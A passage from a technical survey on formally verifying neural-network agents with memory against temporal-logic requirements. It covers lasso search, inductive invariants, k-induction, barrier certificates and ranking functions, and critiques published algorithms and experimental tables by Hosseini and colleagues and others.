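Hosseini and colleagues tried bounded checks and lasso search together on a pendulum that starts in an uncertain position. The agent observes the horizontal and vertical position of the free end, but not the velocity, and can apply a torque between −2 and 2. The requirement is ◇(y ≥ 1 − ε), where y is the height of the free end, which is 1 when the pendulum is upright. They tested ε at 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, which correspond to getting within about 32, 26, 18 and 8 degrees of upright.

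They trained three networks, one with a recurrent layer of 10 units, one with a layer of 20 and one with two layers of 10. That makes 12 cases, each with a search depth of 20 steps and a time limit of 10,000 seconds. The program tried bound propagation first, which settled none of the 12, and then recursive MILP. These are the times for the two larger networks, with the step at which each check ended:

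| Network | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 2,156 s, step 19 | 6,903 s, step 20 | 5,314 s, step 20 | 6,012 s, step 20 |
| 2 × 10 units | 8,626 s, step 18 | over 10,000 s | over 10,000 s | over 10,000 s |

All four checks on the network with 10 units finished sooner than any of these. The paper shows the verdicts by colour, and its only comment on them is that this network performs worst.

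The step numbers imply some of the verdicts on the larger networks. The check of the 20-unit network with ε = 0.15 ended at step 19, before reaching the full search depth, so it must have returned True or False. False would be inconsistent with the other three checks of this network, which ran to the full depth. An execution that never gets within 32 degrees of upright never gets within 26, 18 or 8 degrees either, so a lasso found by step 19 would have ended those searches by then too. The verdict should therefore be True, meaning that this agent always brings the pendulum within 32 degrees of upright in at most 19 steps. The other three verdicts are most plausibly Unknown, although True or False at the very last step is possible.

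For the two-layer network, the three checks that timed out are Unknown. The remaining check reached a verdict at step 18, which is again more likely to be True. The argument is weaker here because the solver may have been too slow to find the same lasso in the other three cases.

An error in the lasso test would not affect the True verdicts, because they come from the bounded check. The formula printed for that check starts at step 1 and so ignores the starting position, but this can only make a proof harder to find. The Unknown verdicts would also be unaffected. A real lasso always makes two of the sets overlap, so if the printed test completed its search and found no overlap, there was no lasso. Only the False verdicts are in doubt. If the program used the printed test, an agent with a False verdict might actually satisfy the requirement, or the correct verdict might be Unknown. Given the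 paper's comment, such errors are most likely for the 10-unit network.

The danger is probably smaller for this agent than for the examples with a single number. Its joint state consists of the pendulum's angle and velocity and ten memory values, 12 numbers in all. If the environment adds no disturbances, the starting angle and velocity determine everything that follows, so two executions have at most four free numbers between them. An overlap must satisfy 12 equations, so accidental overlaps should be rare unless many of the memory units are stuck at 0, as ReLU units can be. Genuine lassos should be rarer still, because a single execution has only two free numbers.

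Any False verdict in this experiment is therefore worth replaying. A correct lasso comes with a starting state and two step numbers, so running the agent from that state for at most 20 steps shows whether the joint state repeats.

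## Invariants: proving that something holds for ever

No number of checked steps can prove □p, so a proof has to show why the system can't leave the safe states however long it runs. The usual way is to find an inductive invariant, a set of safe joint states that contains every initial state and that no step can leave.

### One step instead of infinitely many

In symbols, a set I of joint states is an inductive invariant if X₀ × H₀ ⊆ I and if e(x, h) ⊆ I for every (x, h) in I. If p also holds at every joint state in I, then S ⊨ □p. The proof takes three lines:

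1. Every execution starts in I, because I contains all the initial joint states.
2. If an execution is in I at step t, it is also in I at step t + 1, because no step leaves I.
3. So every execution is in I at every step, and p holds everywhere in I.

A solver can check all of these conditions. For the second, it searches for a joint state in I with a successor outside I. If I consists of finitely many linear pieces, MILP can do this search exactly with a single copy of the system's constraints. For the Lunar Lander agent described earlier, that copy has 64 recurrent units, compared with 640 for a ten-step check.

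The hard part is finding I. The set of safe states is often not an invariant. For example, a cart may be inside its limits but moving outwards so fast that the next step takes it past them. I must leave out such states, which is possible only if the system never reaches them. If the solver finds a step that leaves I, then I is not an invariant, but □p may still hold, because the step may start from an unreachable state.

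Over-approximation is as safe here as in bounded proofs. If a box that contains all the successors of I lies inside I, the real successors do too. If part of the box lies outside I, the result is Unknown. Hosseini and colleagues' search for invariants can use either MILP or bound propagation, but with bound propagation it must return Unknown instead of False.

### An exact step on the small network

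In the small example network, the memory z starts at 0 and changes to ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z) at each step. Interval bounds could prove z ≤ 2 after two steps but not after three. To prove it for every step, we can try 0 ≤ z ≤ 2 as an invariant. The starting value satisfies this, and z never falls below 0 because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. As calculated earlier, y₁ − y₂ is never positive, so the new z is at most the old z. If z was at most 2 before a step, it is therefore at most 2 afterwards, which proves □(z ≤ 2).

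The second unit is stable, so a solver has to consider only two unstable ReLUs, which give four combinations. The earlier check had 64 combinations, and its result covered only three steps.

Interval bounds can't complete this proof. If z lies between 0 and 2, they give an upper bound of 1 − 0 + 2 = 3 for the next value. A larger candidate doesn't help, because if z lies between 0 and b, they give b + 1. The linear bounds give b + 0.5, which is still larger than b. Some loss of precision may be harmless in a bounded check, but here the new bound must be no larger than the old one, so any loss at the upper limit makes the proof fail. Splitting the unit y₁ into its active and inactive cases, and using linear bounds in each, is enough to remove this loss.

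### Why the invariant must mention the memory

Consider an agent that pushes a cart right and left in turn:

action = 1 − 2h, h′ = 1 − h, x′ = x + action, with x = h = 0 at the start

The joint state (x, h) alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 always holds. But this condition is not inductive, because it also allows the joint state (1, 0), where the agent pushes right and x becomes 2. The system never reaches (1, 0), but the condition does not exclude it.

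Adding the correct range for the memory, 0 ≤ h ≤ 1, doesn't exclude it either. No box of finite width works. A box that contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (b, 0), where b is the largest x in the box, and from there the cart moves to b + 1.

The missing information is that the memory matches the position. If x = h, then x′ = x + 1 − 2h = 1 − h = h′, so the condition x = h is inductive. That condition alone allows x = h = 5, so the full invariant is x = h and 0 ≤ h ≤ 1. The update h′ = 1 − h also preserves these bounds.

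In a trained agent, the relation between memory and environment is unlikely to be this simple. The joint state in the earlier Cart Pole example has 36 numbers, which form 630 pairs, and a useful relation may involve more than two numbers at once.

### The one-step check of 2023

Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 algorithm for □C uses C itself as the candidate invariant instead of looking for such relations. It first computes a set called *acts*, which should contain every action the agent could take while the environment stays in C. It then uses a MILP solver to check whether any state in C, combined with any action in *acts*, can lead outside C. If none can, and the initial states lie in C, then C holds forever. The printed algorithm leaves out the condition on the initial states, but it is easy to add.

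For the alternating agent, C is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the possible actions are 1 and −1. The check combines x = 1 with the action 1, gets x = 2 and fails. The printed algorithm then returns False, although □C is true. Hosseini and Lomuscio's soundness argument covers only True results, so the algorithm should return Unknown instead of False.

As written, the check also pairs states with actions the agent would never take in them. The 2023 algorithm for bounded formulas has the same flaw. Sharing the state variable between the constraints fixes this for agents without memory. But the alternating agent would still fail, because the check would allow h = 0 at x = 1.

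A more serious problem is that the algorithm computes *acts* by working backwards through the network from C, as if the agent's actions were states of the environment, and this can discard memory values that really occur. For example, suppose the memory h starts at 0 and never changes, the action is 5 − h, the environment copies the action into x, and C is again 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The backward pass keeps only the values of h from 4 to 5, for which the action lies between 0 and 1, so the check succeeds and the algorithm returns True. But h is actually 0, so after one step x is 5, which is outside C.

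Hosseini and Lomuscio say it is straightforward to show that *acts* contains all possible actions, but they give no proof, and the example shows that this isn't true in general. One repair is to compute *acts* from a set of memory values that contains the initial ones and that the agent can't leave while its observations come from C. This set is an invariant for the memory alone, and their soundness argument works with it. The three-page abstract reports no experiments with the algorithm.

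### Searching from the initial states and from all states

The 2025 framework searches for an invariant over joint states, so the invariant can capture relations between memory and environment. Hosseini and colleagues combine two searches, which they name after the minimal and the maximal invariant.

The minimal search computes the reachable sets P⁽⁰⁾, P⁽¹⁾, P⁽²⁾ and so on, and returns False if one of them contains a violation. It returns True when a new set contains only joint states that have already appeared. The union of the sets is then the smallest invariant, because every invariant must contain all the reachable states. For the alternating agent, the search visits (0, 0) and (1, 1), reaches (0, 0) again at step 2 and stops.

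The maximal search starts from all joint states, reachable or not, and computes the set of states the system can be in after one step, after two, and so on. Each set is contained in the one before. If every state in the set for step t is safe, then every execution is safe from step t on, wherever it started. The search then checks the steps before t from the real initial states.

This works well if the starting state has little effect on later states. Suppose x halves at every step, may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, starts at 0.1, and must never exceed 0.3. Starting from anywhere in the range, x is between 0 and 0.5 after one step and between 0 and 0.25 after two, so two steps are enough. The minimal search would never finish, because 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on are all new states.

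As printed, the combined search never checks the initial states. A system that starts in an unsafe state, moves to a safe one in the first step and stays there would get the verdict True. Checking p at step 0 fixes this.

Both searches can fail on the halving system if x starts at 1 and the requirement is □(x > 0). The minimal search finds 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on without end. The maximal search computes the ranges from 0 to 1, from 0 to 1/2 and from 0 to 1/4, all of which contain the unsafe value 0. Yet the set 0 < x ≤ 1 is an invariant, because half of any number in it is also in it, and a solver can confirm this in one step.

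This invariant also refutes ◇(x ≤ 0). A lasso search can't do that, because x never repeats a value and so no lasso exists.

Both searches fail because they only move fixed starting sets forward. Neither checks a set larger than the set of reachable states but smaller than the set of all states, such as the invariant 0 < x ≤ 1. A verifier that deliberately enlarges the reachable set may therefore succeed where an exact one never stops. The 2023 check does prove this requirement, because its candidate is the safe set x > 0.

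Some true requirements □p have no invariant made of finitely many linear pieces with rational coefficients, so no search for such invariants can succeed on every true requirement, even with unlimited time. If every true □p had one, a program could list all such sets and check them one by one, while a second program looked for a violation at step 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of the two would always stop, so checking □p would be decidable, which it isn't.

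### Using several past steps

With k-induction, a verifier can sometimes avoid describing the invariant. It proves □p in two parts:

- From the initial states, p holds at steps 0 to k − 1.
- Whenever p holds at k successive joint states, starting anywhere, it also holds at the next one.

With k = 1, the safe set itself must be inductive. Larger values of k exclude states that are safe but could not have followed several safe steps.

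In the alternating agent, x changes by (1 − 2h) + (1 − 2(1 − h)) = 0 over two steps, whatever h was at the start. So if x is within its limits at two successive steps, it is also within them at the next, because it returns to its value from two steps earlier. Induction with k = 2 therefore proves the requirement without using the relation x = h.

As with the earlier step counter, impossible memory values can defeat the method. Suppose the memory doubles at each step and the agent acts once it exceeds 1:

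h′ = 2h, action = ReLU(h − 1), x′ = x + action, with x = h = 0 at the start

The memory stays at 0, so the agent never moves and □(x ≤ 0) is true. But k-induction must also cover a memory value of one millionth, which allows 21 safe steps before x rises. Smaller positive values allow longer delays, so the method fails for every k. With h ≤ 0 added to the requirement, k = 1 is enough.

The next table compares the methods on these examples. The maximal search starts with every possible value of the memory, and "never" means that the search doesn't stop.

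| System | Requirement | Minimal search | Maximal search | Smallest k for k-induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | □(z ≤ 2) | step 1 | never | 1 |
| Alternating agent | □(0 ≤ x ≤ 1) | step 2 | never | 2 |
| Halving from 0.1 | □(x ≤ 0.3) | never | after 2 steps | 1 |
| Halving from 1 | □(x > 0) | never | never | 1 |
| Doubling memory | □(x ≤ 0) | step 1 | never | none |

Amir and colleagues' tool whiRL 2.0 uses k-induction for both safety and "eventually" properties. Their agent Aurora has a ten-step window instead of a hidden state. This suits k-induction because after ten steps everything in the window comes from the steps the solver is examining. An impossible starting value can persist in a hidden state for much longer, as the doubling example shows.

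### The Cart Pole test

Hosseini and colleagues tested their search on three recurrent agents for Cart Pole, one with a layer of 16 units, one with a layer of 32 and one with two layers of 16. The cart starts at the centre with the pole vertical, and the requirement is □(θ ≤ ε ∧ |x| ≤ 1), with ε set to π/40, π/30, π/20 or π/10 (4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees). The search could go up to step 9 and had 10,000 seconds per case. MILP settled all the cases that reached a verdict. The table gives the time, the step at which the search ended and the kind of invariant, if the paper marks one.

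| Agent | π/40 | π/30 | π/20 | π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | 2.7 s, step 2 | 2.3 s, step 1 | 2.0 s, step 1 | 2.3 s, step 1 |
| 32 units | 41.3 s, step 3, minimal | over 10,000 s, step 9 | 7,571 s, step 8 | over 10,000 s, step 9 |
| 2 × 16 units | 9.8 s, step 1, maximal | 5.3 s, step 1, maximal | 9.3 s, step 1, maximal | 11.7 s, step 2, minimal |

The verdict is False in every case for the agent with 16 units and True in every case for the one with two layers. The paper's only comment on the agent with 32 units is that it is harder to verify.

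These entries are inconsistent, because an execution that stays within a narrow limit also stays within every wider one. For the agent with 16 units, the search found violations of the three wider limits at step 1. Each of these also violates the π/40 limit, so the search for that limit should also have ended at step 1, not step 2.

The agent with 32 units presents a bigger problem, because the reachable sets don't depend on the limit. If they stopped growing at step 3 in the π/40 case, they did so in the other three cases too, and those searches should have returned True by step 3, but two of them ran out of time. The π/20 search ended at step 8 without a marked invariant, which according to the algorithm means it found a violation. That violation would also refute the π/40 requirement, which is listed as proved in the same row.

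For the two-layer agent, a maximal invariant at step 1 would mean that every state is safe, because the printed algorithm tests its starting set at that step. But the paper gives cart positions up to 4.8, far outside the limit of 1. Also, if every state met the π/40 requirement, the π/10 search would have stopped at step 1 too.

Perhaps the program starts the maximal search from the safe states, much as the 2023 check does. A narrow limit could then pass where a wider one fails, which would explain the last row but not the other two. The promised source code could resolve the question. Publishing the invariants would be even better, because anyone with a solver could check each of them in a single step.

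The formula also limits the angle on one side only. A pole that tips far to the left still satisfies θ ≤ ε, so even a correct proof of the printed requirement would not show that the pole stays up. The intended requirement was probably |θ| ≤ ε, but the table doesn't show which version the program checked.

### Inferred bounds on the memory

In earlier work, *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) looked for invariants of the recurrent network alone, to avoid unrolling it. They studied networks in an open loop, where outputs do not affect later inputs.

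Their method puts linear bounds on each memory unit, so that its value at step t, counting from 1, lies between α(t − 1) and β(t − 1). They replace the memory units with inputs that may take any values within these bounds, and add t as a further input. The result is a feed-forward network of almost the same size as the original. If no input to this network violates the requirement, then no input sequence up to the chosen length violates it in the original network.

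In the paper's example, a memory unit adds up inputs between −3 and 3 and applies a ReLU at each step. Before step t, the stored value is at most 3(t − 1), because it starts at 0 and grows by at most 3 per step. The output at step t is therefore at most 3t, so it can't reach 16 within five steps.

For a single memory unit, the tool finds the slope of the bound by binary search. It tries a steeper slope if the solver can't prove the proposed bound, and a flatter one if the bound holds but is too loose to prove the requirement.

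Several units in the same layer are harder to bound, because each bound may depend on the others. Suppose the new value of one unit is its old value plus that of a second unit, minus an input between −3 and 3. If the second unit stays at 0, a slope of 8 works for the first, since 8(t − 1) + 3 is at most 8t. If the second unit needs a slope of 2, a slope of 8 no longer works for the first at step 4, because the bounds from step 3 allow a value of 24 + 6 + 3 = 33, which exceeds 32. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use MILP to choose all the slopes in a layer together.

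They tested the method on six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each, including one or two recurrent layers of 2, 4 or 8 units. They checked whether a small change to a voice sample could make the second most likely speaker overtake the first, using sequences of 2 to 20 steps. The tool proved that it could not in 1,919 of 2,850 checks (67 per cent), and the other 931 were inconclusive. The median time was 5.4 seconds. On a smaller network, the tool handled 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours.

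The method was less successful on longer sequences because the straight lines kept rising, while the real values typically didn't. This also makes the bounds unsuitable for most unbounded requirements. If a memory unit jumps to 1 at the first step and stays there, any valid upper line must have a slope of at least 1, so it eventually passes every fixed limit. A horizontal line would avoid this, but lines of this form start at 0, so a horizontal one is valid only if the unit never exceeds 0. The small network's memory meets this condition, but few useful memories would.

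For a closed loop, the bounds would also have to include the environment. The alternating agent's memory stays between 0 and 1 forever, but this doesn't show that the cart does too.

### Barrier certificates and contracts

Control engineers often describe an invariant by a function instead of a list of inequalities. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most 0 at every initial state and above 0 at every unsafe one, and no step may lead from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is positive. The states with B ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. B can be curved, so it can fit shapes that would need many linear pieces.

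One way to find a certificate is to train a neural network to act as B and then verify the three conditions. FOSSIL, a tool by Abate and colleagues, automates this. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and says that more flexible learned certificates are harder to verify. It also cites an extension to systems such as power networks, which combine differential equations with algebraic ones.

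A certificate that depends only on the environment's state has the same weakness as the condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. If the set where B ≤ 0 is closed and bounded, no function B of x alone works for the alternating agent, because the agent might push right at the largest x in the set and leave it. A function of the joint state does work, such as B = max(|x − h|, −x, x − 1), which is at most 0 exactly on the invariant found earlier. For a trained agent, B would have to take every memory unit as an input, and verifying B would mean reasoning about the agent's network and the certificate's network together.

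Compositional methods split the proof into parts for different tools. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis use such a method to prove safety over an infinite horizon. Their neural controller, unlike the environment, has no state, so the invariant needs no hidden state.

Sirman and colleagues also divide the work. They use a contract, which is a condition on single decisions that is enough to keep the whole loop safe. Their controller is a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations, so the concentration must never exceed a limit L. The network has layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units and takes as input the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

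In their model, the concentration from one dose rises to a peak and then declines. The peak is proportional to the dose, so a dose D raises the concentration by at most mD, where m depends on the patient. If f(c) is the dose at concentration c, the contract is

c + m f(c) ≤ L for every c from 0 to L

With L = 40 and m = 0.02, for example, a patient at 30 may receive a dose of at most 500.

We prove that this is enough for all time by induction on the number of doses. The interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so when the next dose is due, the contributions of all earlier doses are already falling. If the total is c at that moment, it can reach at most c + m f(c) before the following dose, which is within L by the contract.

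The curves of rising and falling concentration involve exponentials, which most verifiers for neural networks can't handle, so Sirman and colleagues prove that part of the argument in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written by people. They use the neural-network verifier Marabou only for the contract, which is linear in the network's output. Retraining the network therefore requires rechecking only the contract.

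The formula for the total adds up the doses given during treatment but leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, even though the first decision depends on it. That drug also declines, so the same argument should work with it included.

The dosing network has no memory, so past doses affect it only through the current concentration. For a recurrent controller, the simplest contract would have to hold for every hidden state. The alternating agent can't meet this contract, because with h = 0 it would push right at x = 1. Its contract would have to assume x = h before each step and guarantee x′ = h′ after it, so whoever writes the proof would first have to find out what the agent's memory represents.

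## Until, release and requirements that recur for ever

Finite paths, lassos and invariants each work for some temporal claims but not others. The table below, slightly reworded from one by Hosseini and colleagues, shows which claims each can settle. "Yes" means the method works in some cases but may return Unknown in others.

| Method | Verdict | ψ R φ | □φ | ψ U φ | ◇φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
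| Finite paths | True | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Finite paths | False | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lasso | True | no | no | no | no |
| Lasso | False | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Invariant | True | yes | yes | no | no |
| Invariant | False | no | no | yes | yes |

Suppose for now that φ and ψ are constraints on a single state. Most of the entries for □ and ◇ then follow from the previous two sections. An invariant on which φ never holds also refutes ◇φ, because no execution reaches a state where φ holds. But an invariant can't prove ◇φ, because staying inside a set doesn't show that the system ever reaches a particular state in it. It can't refute □φ either, because the states in it that violate φ may be unreachable.

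In the table, a lasso never proves a formula, because it is a single execution and a True verdict covers all executions. The entry for refuting □φ is "no" because the path up to a bad state is already enough to refute it. A lasso that passes through that state also refutes □φ, but the loop isn't needed.

An until formula ψ U φ can fail in two ways. If ψ fails before φ has held, a finite path is a counterexample. If φ never holds, the verifier needs a lasso or an invariant that excludes φ to show the failure. The verifier can prove the formula with finite paths by showing that, on every execution, φ holds at some step no later than k and ψ holds at every step before that.

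### The bounded formulas for until and release

Proofs and refutations by finite paths need different bounded formulas. Hosseini and colleagues give only one for each operator, and both include a deadline. A proof of ψ U≤k φ also proves ψ U φ, but a failure of ψ U≤k φ may only mean that φ comes after the deadline. To refute ψ U φ, the verifier must find a step i where ψ fails and φ has failed at every step up to and including i.

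The printed formula for release also swaps ψ and φ. It requires ψ at every step up to some step i below the limit k, but φ only at step i. With k = 2, a lander that is on the ground at steps 0 and 1, moving fast at step 0 and slowly at step 1, satisfies this formula but violates landed R slow. Once ψ and φ are swapped back, a proof of the bounded formula does prove ψ R φ. However, the corrected formula still requires ψ to hold within the limit, so a lander that hovers slowly for longer than that violates it but satisfies landed R slow. A path violates ψ R φ when φ fails at some step and ψ has not held at any earlier step. The "yes" entries for finite paths are therefore right, but the printed formula for until justifies only the True verdict, and the one for release justifies neither verdict.

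The published proof for invariants establishes ψ R φ by proving □φ. This is sound but stricter than necessary, because □φ requires φ to hold even after ψ has held. It is enough to find a set I of joint states such that I contains every initial state, φ holds at every state in I, and every step from a state in I where ψ is false ends in I. An execution then stays in I up to and including the first step at which ψ holds, and what it does afterwards doesn't matter.

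### Why a lasso doesn't help with release

The caption of the published table uses lassos and release as its example of a method that can't be used for a formula. That fits the True row, but the False row has a "yes", and the accompanying proof describes a procedure for it:

1. Search for a lasso that refutes ◇ψ.
2. If there is one, check whether φ can fail within a fixed number of steps. If it can, return False.

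Hosseini and colleagues argue that after step 1 the system will never satisfy ψ, so any failure of φ violates the formula. But the lasso shows only that one execution never satisfies ψ, and φ may fail on a different one. The following counterexample is not from the paper. Suppose that a lander has exactly two possible executions, depending on the wind, and must satisfy landed R slow:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 and later |
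|---|---|---|---|
| With an updraught | airborne, slow | airborne, slow | airborne, slow |
| Without it | airborne, slow | landed, slow | landed, fast |

With the updraught, the lander hovers in one place forever and its memory doesn't change, so the joint state repeats. It is slow at every step, so this execution satisfies the formula. Without the updraught, the lander touches down slowly at step 1 and then slides down a slope. This execution also satisfies the formula, because the touchdown ended the speed limit. The correct verdict is therefore True, but the published procedure finds the hovering lasso, then a fast state at step 2 of the other execution, and returns False.

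Requiring both on the same execution would repair the procedure but make the lasso unnecessary. An execution violates ψ R φ if φ fails at some step and ψ has not held at any earlier step, which a finite path can show. □φ is the special case of ψ R φ in which ψ is never true, so the entry for lassos should be "no" for both formulas.

The corresponding argument for until is correct, because one lasso on which φ never holds is enough to violate ψ U φ.

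### Proving that something keeps happening

The table has no columns for □◇p ("p holds infinitely often") or ◇□p ("p eventually becomes true and stays true"), but the methods can be combined to prove properties of either kind.

For □◇p, the verifier needs an invariant I and a number k such that every path starting in I reaches p within k steps. The system is in I at every step, so it always reaches p again within k steps. The solver first checks that no step leaves I and then runs a bounded check that starts from I instead of the initial states.

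The alternating agent from the previous section, which moves a cart back and forth between 0 and 1, satisfies □◇(x ≥ 1). The invariant that proved its safety, x = h and 0 ≤ h ≤ 1, is too loose to prove this, because it also contains the joint state x = h = 0.3, from which the cart alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 without ever reaching 1. Adding the condition that h is either 0 or 1 leaves only the joint states (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each leads to the other, so x ≥ 1 holds within one step of both, and k = 1 proves the requirement. The looser invariant is enough for □◇(x ≥ 0.5), because any two successive positions add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more.

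This method proves □◇≤k p, which is stronger than □◇p. It can't succeed if the time between visits has no upper limit.

### Liveness in whiRL 2.0

The tool whiRL 2.0 uses a version of this argument in which the invariant contains every state. Amir and colleagues divide the states into good and bad, and count a liveness property as satisfied if every infinite execution visits good states infinitely often. An execution that violates the property eventually visits only bad states, so it contains runs of bad states of every length. The property therefore holds if, for some k, the search described earlier finds no run of k bad states. The tool alternates this search with one for violations from the initial states, and raises k by one whenever neither is conclusive.

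Its liveness results are the two proofs mentioned earlier for the congestion controller Aurora, with k = 2 for excellent network conditions and k = 5 for poor ones. Both proofs limit how many decisions Aurora can make before it changes its sending rate in the right direction, which is stronger than showing that it eventually does so. Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions, which it should never do. The proof with k = 2 shows that it never makes two decisions in a row without raising the rate while those conditions last. In poor conditions, it makes at most four decisions in a row without lowering the rate.

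The paper's main text describes poor network conditions as long delays and heavy packet loss, but the formal property in the appendix defines them more narrowly. It requires data to leave the sender at least twice as fast as it arrives, and delays to stay close to their minimum. This describes a network that drops excess packets immediately instead of queuing them, so the proof doesn't cover congestion that builds up long queues.

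Aurora is the only one of the three case studies with liveness properties. Pensieve picks the resolution of streamed video, and its executions end when the download does, so Amir and colleagues treat all its requirements as safety properties. The requirements for DeepRM, a job scheduler, concern single decisions. None of the three agents has a hidden state. For a recurrent agent, the search would usually have to start from a smaller invariant, as it did with the earlier step counter.

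### Settling for good, and failing to

To prove ◇□p, the verifier looks for a set J of joint states such that p holds in every state in J and no step leaves J. It then shows that every execution enters J within k steps. For example, suppose x starts at 1 and halves at every step. After two steps x is 0.25, which is in the set 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.3. No step leaves this set, so ◇□(x ≤ 0.3) is true. For a pendulum, J would have to exclude states in which the pendulum is upright but moving too fast for the agent to keep it upright.

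A lasso can refute both kinds of requirement. It refutes □◇p if p never holds on the loop, even if p holds on the stem, because the system passes through the stem only once. For example, a pendulum that swings through the top once and then repeats the same low swing satisfies ◇upright but violates □◇upright. A lasso refutes ◇□p if p fails in at least one state on the loop, so the alternating agent's loop refutes ◇□(x ≥ 1).

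Some violations contain no lasso. The halving system violates □◇(x ≥ 0.5), but x never repeats a value. A finite path and an invariant together prove this violation. After two steps x is in the set 0 < x < 0.5, and no step leaves that set, so x ≥ 0.5 never holds from then on. With disturbances, each state in the set would need only at least one successor in the set, because a single execution is enough to refute the property.

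### Ranking functions

Checking finite paths can prove ◇p only if p holds by the same deadline in every execution. Without such a deadline, the usual tool is a ranking function. Lotan and Shoham (2024) explain in *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic* that this function maps the system's states to a well-founded set, such as the natural numbers, which has no infinite descending sequence. If the rank falls at every step until p holds, p must eventually hold.

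In an earlier example, x starts anywhere above 0 and up to 1, doubles at every step, and has to reach 1. No common deadline exists, but the following rank works:

V(x) = log₂(1/x), rounded up to a whole number

Doubling x lowers V by exactly 1, and V is at least 1 whenever x is below 1. Every starting point has a finite rank, but there is no largest rank.

This V is not piecewise-linear, so MILP can't check it exactly, and no piecewise-linear function with finitely many pieces could replace it. Such a function takes real values, which can decrease forever while staying above 0, as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on do. The proof therefore has to require that the function decreases by at least some fixed amount d at each step and never drops below 0 before p holds. On a bounded set of starting states, the function is always at most some B, so p must hold within about B/d steps, a deadline common to all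 those states.

A piecewise-linear rank V may still be useful for an agent with memory. Suppose a pendulum always gets upright within 200 steps. A bounded check of this needs 200 copies of the agent and its environment, far more than exact methods have handled. Checking that V falls at each step needs only one copy, but finding V is hard, as it is with invariants.

One approach is to train it. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains neural networks as ranking functions on sample executions, partly because even simple systems often need a non-linear rank. The networks in Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, represent an invariant as well, so the method can handle any LTL formula Φ. It starts by translating ¬Φ into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads an execution step by step. Some of the automaton's states are marked, and an execution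 violates Φ exactly when the automaton can visit marked states infinitely often while reading it. The proof consists of an invariant I for the system and automaton together and a rank V such that, inside I,

- V never rises, and
- V falls at every step that leaves a marked state.

V can fall only finitely often, so every execution visits marked states only finitely often, and none violates Φ.

The paper's example is a six-bit counter that starts at 0 and must satisfy a U b, where a holds while the count is below 60 and b holds at 60. The automaton has three states: "waiting" for b, "satisfied" once b has held, and "failed" if a stops holding too early. "Waiting" and "failed" are marked. The invariant excludes "failed", which proves the safety half of until. The rank starts at 61, falls by 1 with each count while the automaton is in "waiting", and drops to 0 once b has held, which proves the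 "eventually" half.

A rank that may stay level also helps with ◇□p. Suppose a pole starts upright. A gust may tip it at most once, at an unknown time, after which it gets up and stays up. Every execution satisfies ◇□upright, but the method with the set J fails. J can't include the upright state before the gust, because a step from there can lead to the tipped state, and if the gust never comes, the pole stays in that first state, outside J, forever. Instead, we can mark the tipped state and give rank 1 to it and the upright state before it, and rank 0 to the upright state after it. The rank never rises, and it falls when the pole leaves the tipped state, which proves ◇□upright.

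Giacobbe and colleagues' method alternates between training the network and checking it with a solver, which returns counterexamples for the next round of training. On hardware designs whose requirements needed both an invariant and a rank, it was faster than the leading model checkers on 61 per cent of tasks, and at least 100 times as fast on 43 per cent. These designs have finitely many states, so any rank takes only finitely many values and can't keep decreasing forever. For a neural agent with real-valued memory, the proof would also need the fixed minimum decrease d.

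Other work on ranks deals with larger classes of systems. Lotan and Shoham use logical formulas that guarantee some rank decreases, without defining the rank explicitly, and they verified several of Dijkstra's self-stabilizing protocols this way. *Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) continues this work for temporal properties of infinite-state systems.

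### How much of LTL the 2025 framework covers

The 2025 framework covers "full LTL" in that it accepts any LTL formula over linear constraints. Since the problem is undecidable, an occasional Unknown is to be expected. But the published experiments cover much less of LTL. The only unbounded formulas Hosseini and colleagues tested were □ and ◇ applied to constraints, on Cart Pole and Pendulum. The nested formulas they tested on Simple Spread were all bounded, and they report no experiment with an unbounded until, release, □◇ or ◇□.

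The theory also has a gap in how it handles nested unbounded formulas. The theorems behind the table allow φ and ψ to be any LTL formulas for which S ⊨ φ and S ⊨ ψ can be solved, but the algorithms sort individual states by whether they satisfy φ. Each state either satisfies a constraint or doesn't, whereas whether □upright holds from a state may depend on how the wind blows next.

The pole with one possible gust gives another counterexample, which is not from the paper. To check ◇□upright, the lasso algorithm collects states that don't satisfy □upright. The natural reading is that these are the states from which the pole might still tip, including the upright state before the gust. The system can stay in that state forever, so the algorithm finds a lasso and returns False. But the pole is always upright on that execution, so the execution satisfies the requirement. Searching for a single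 path instead of overlapping sets doesn't fix this error.

An automaton for the negated formula would avoid the problem, because it follows one execution at a time and never assigns a temporal formula to a state. It has finitely many states, so a MILP encoding could represent its current state with a few binary variables alongside (x, h). A lasso that repeats both (x, h) and the automaton's state, and visits a marked state on its loop, would refute the formula, and an invariant with a rank would prove it. The verifier could then treat every LTL formula the same way, but it would still sometimes return Unknown.

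## What a verdict covers and what it leaves out

A verifier checks a model of the agent and its environment. A verdict that is correct for the model can still be wrong for the real machine, for example because the model simplifies the physics or the machine rounds its numbers.

### True, False and Unknown

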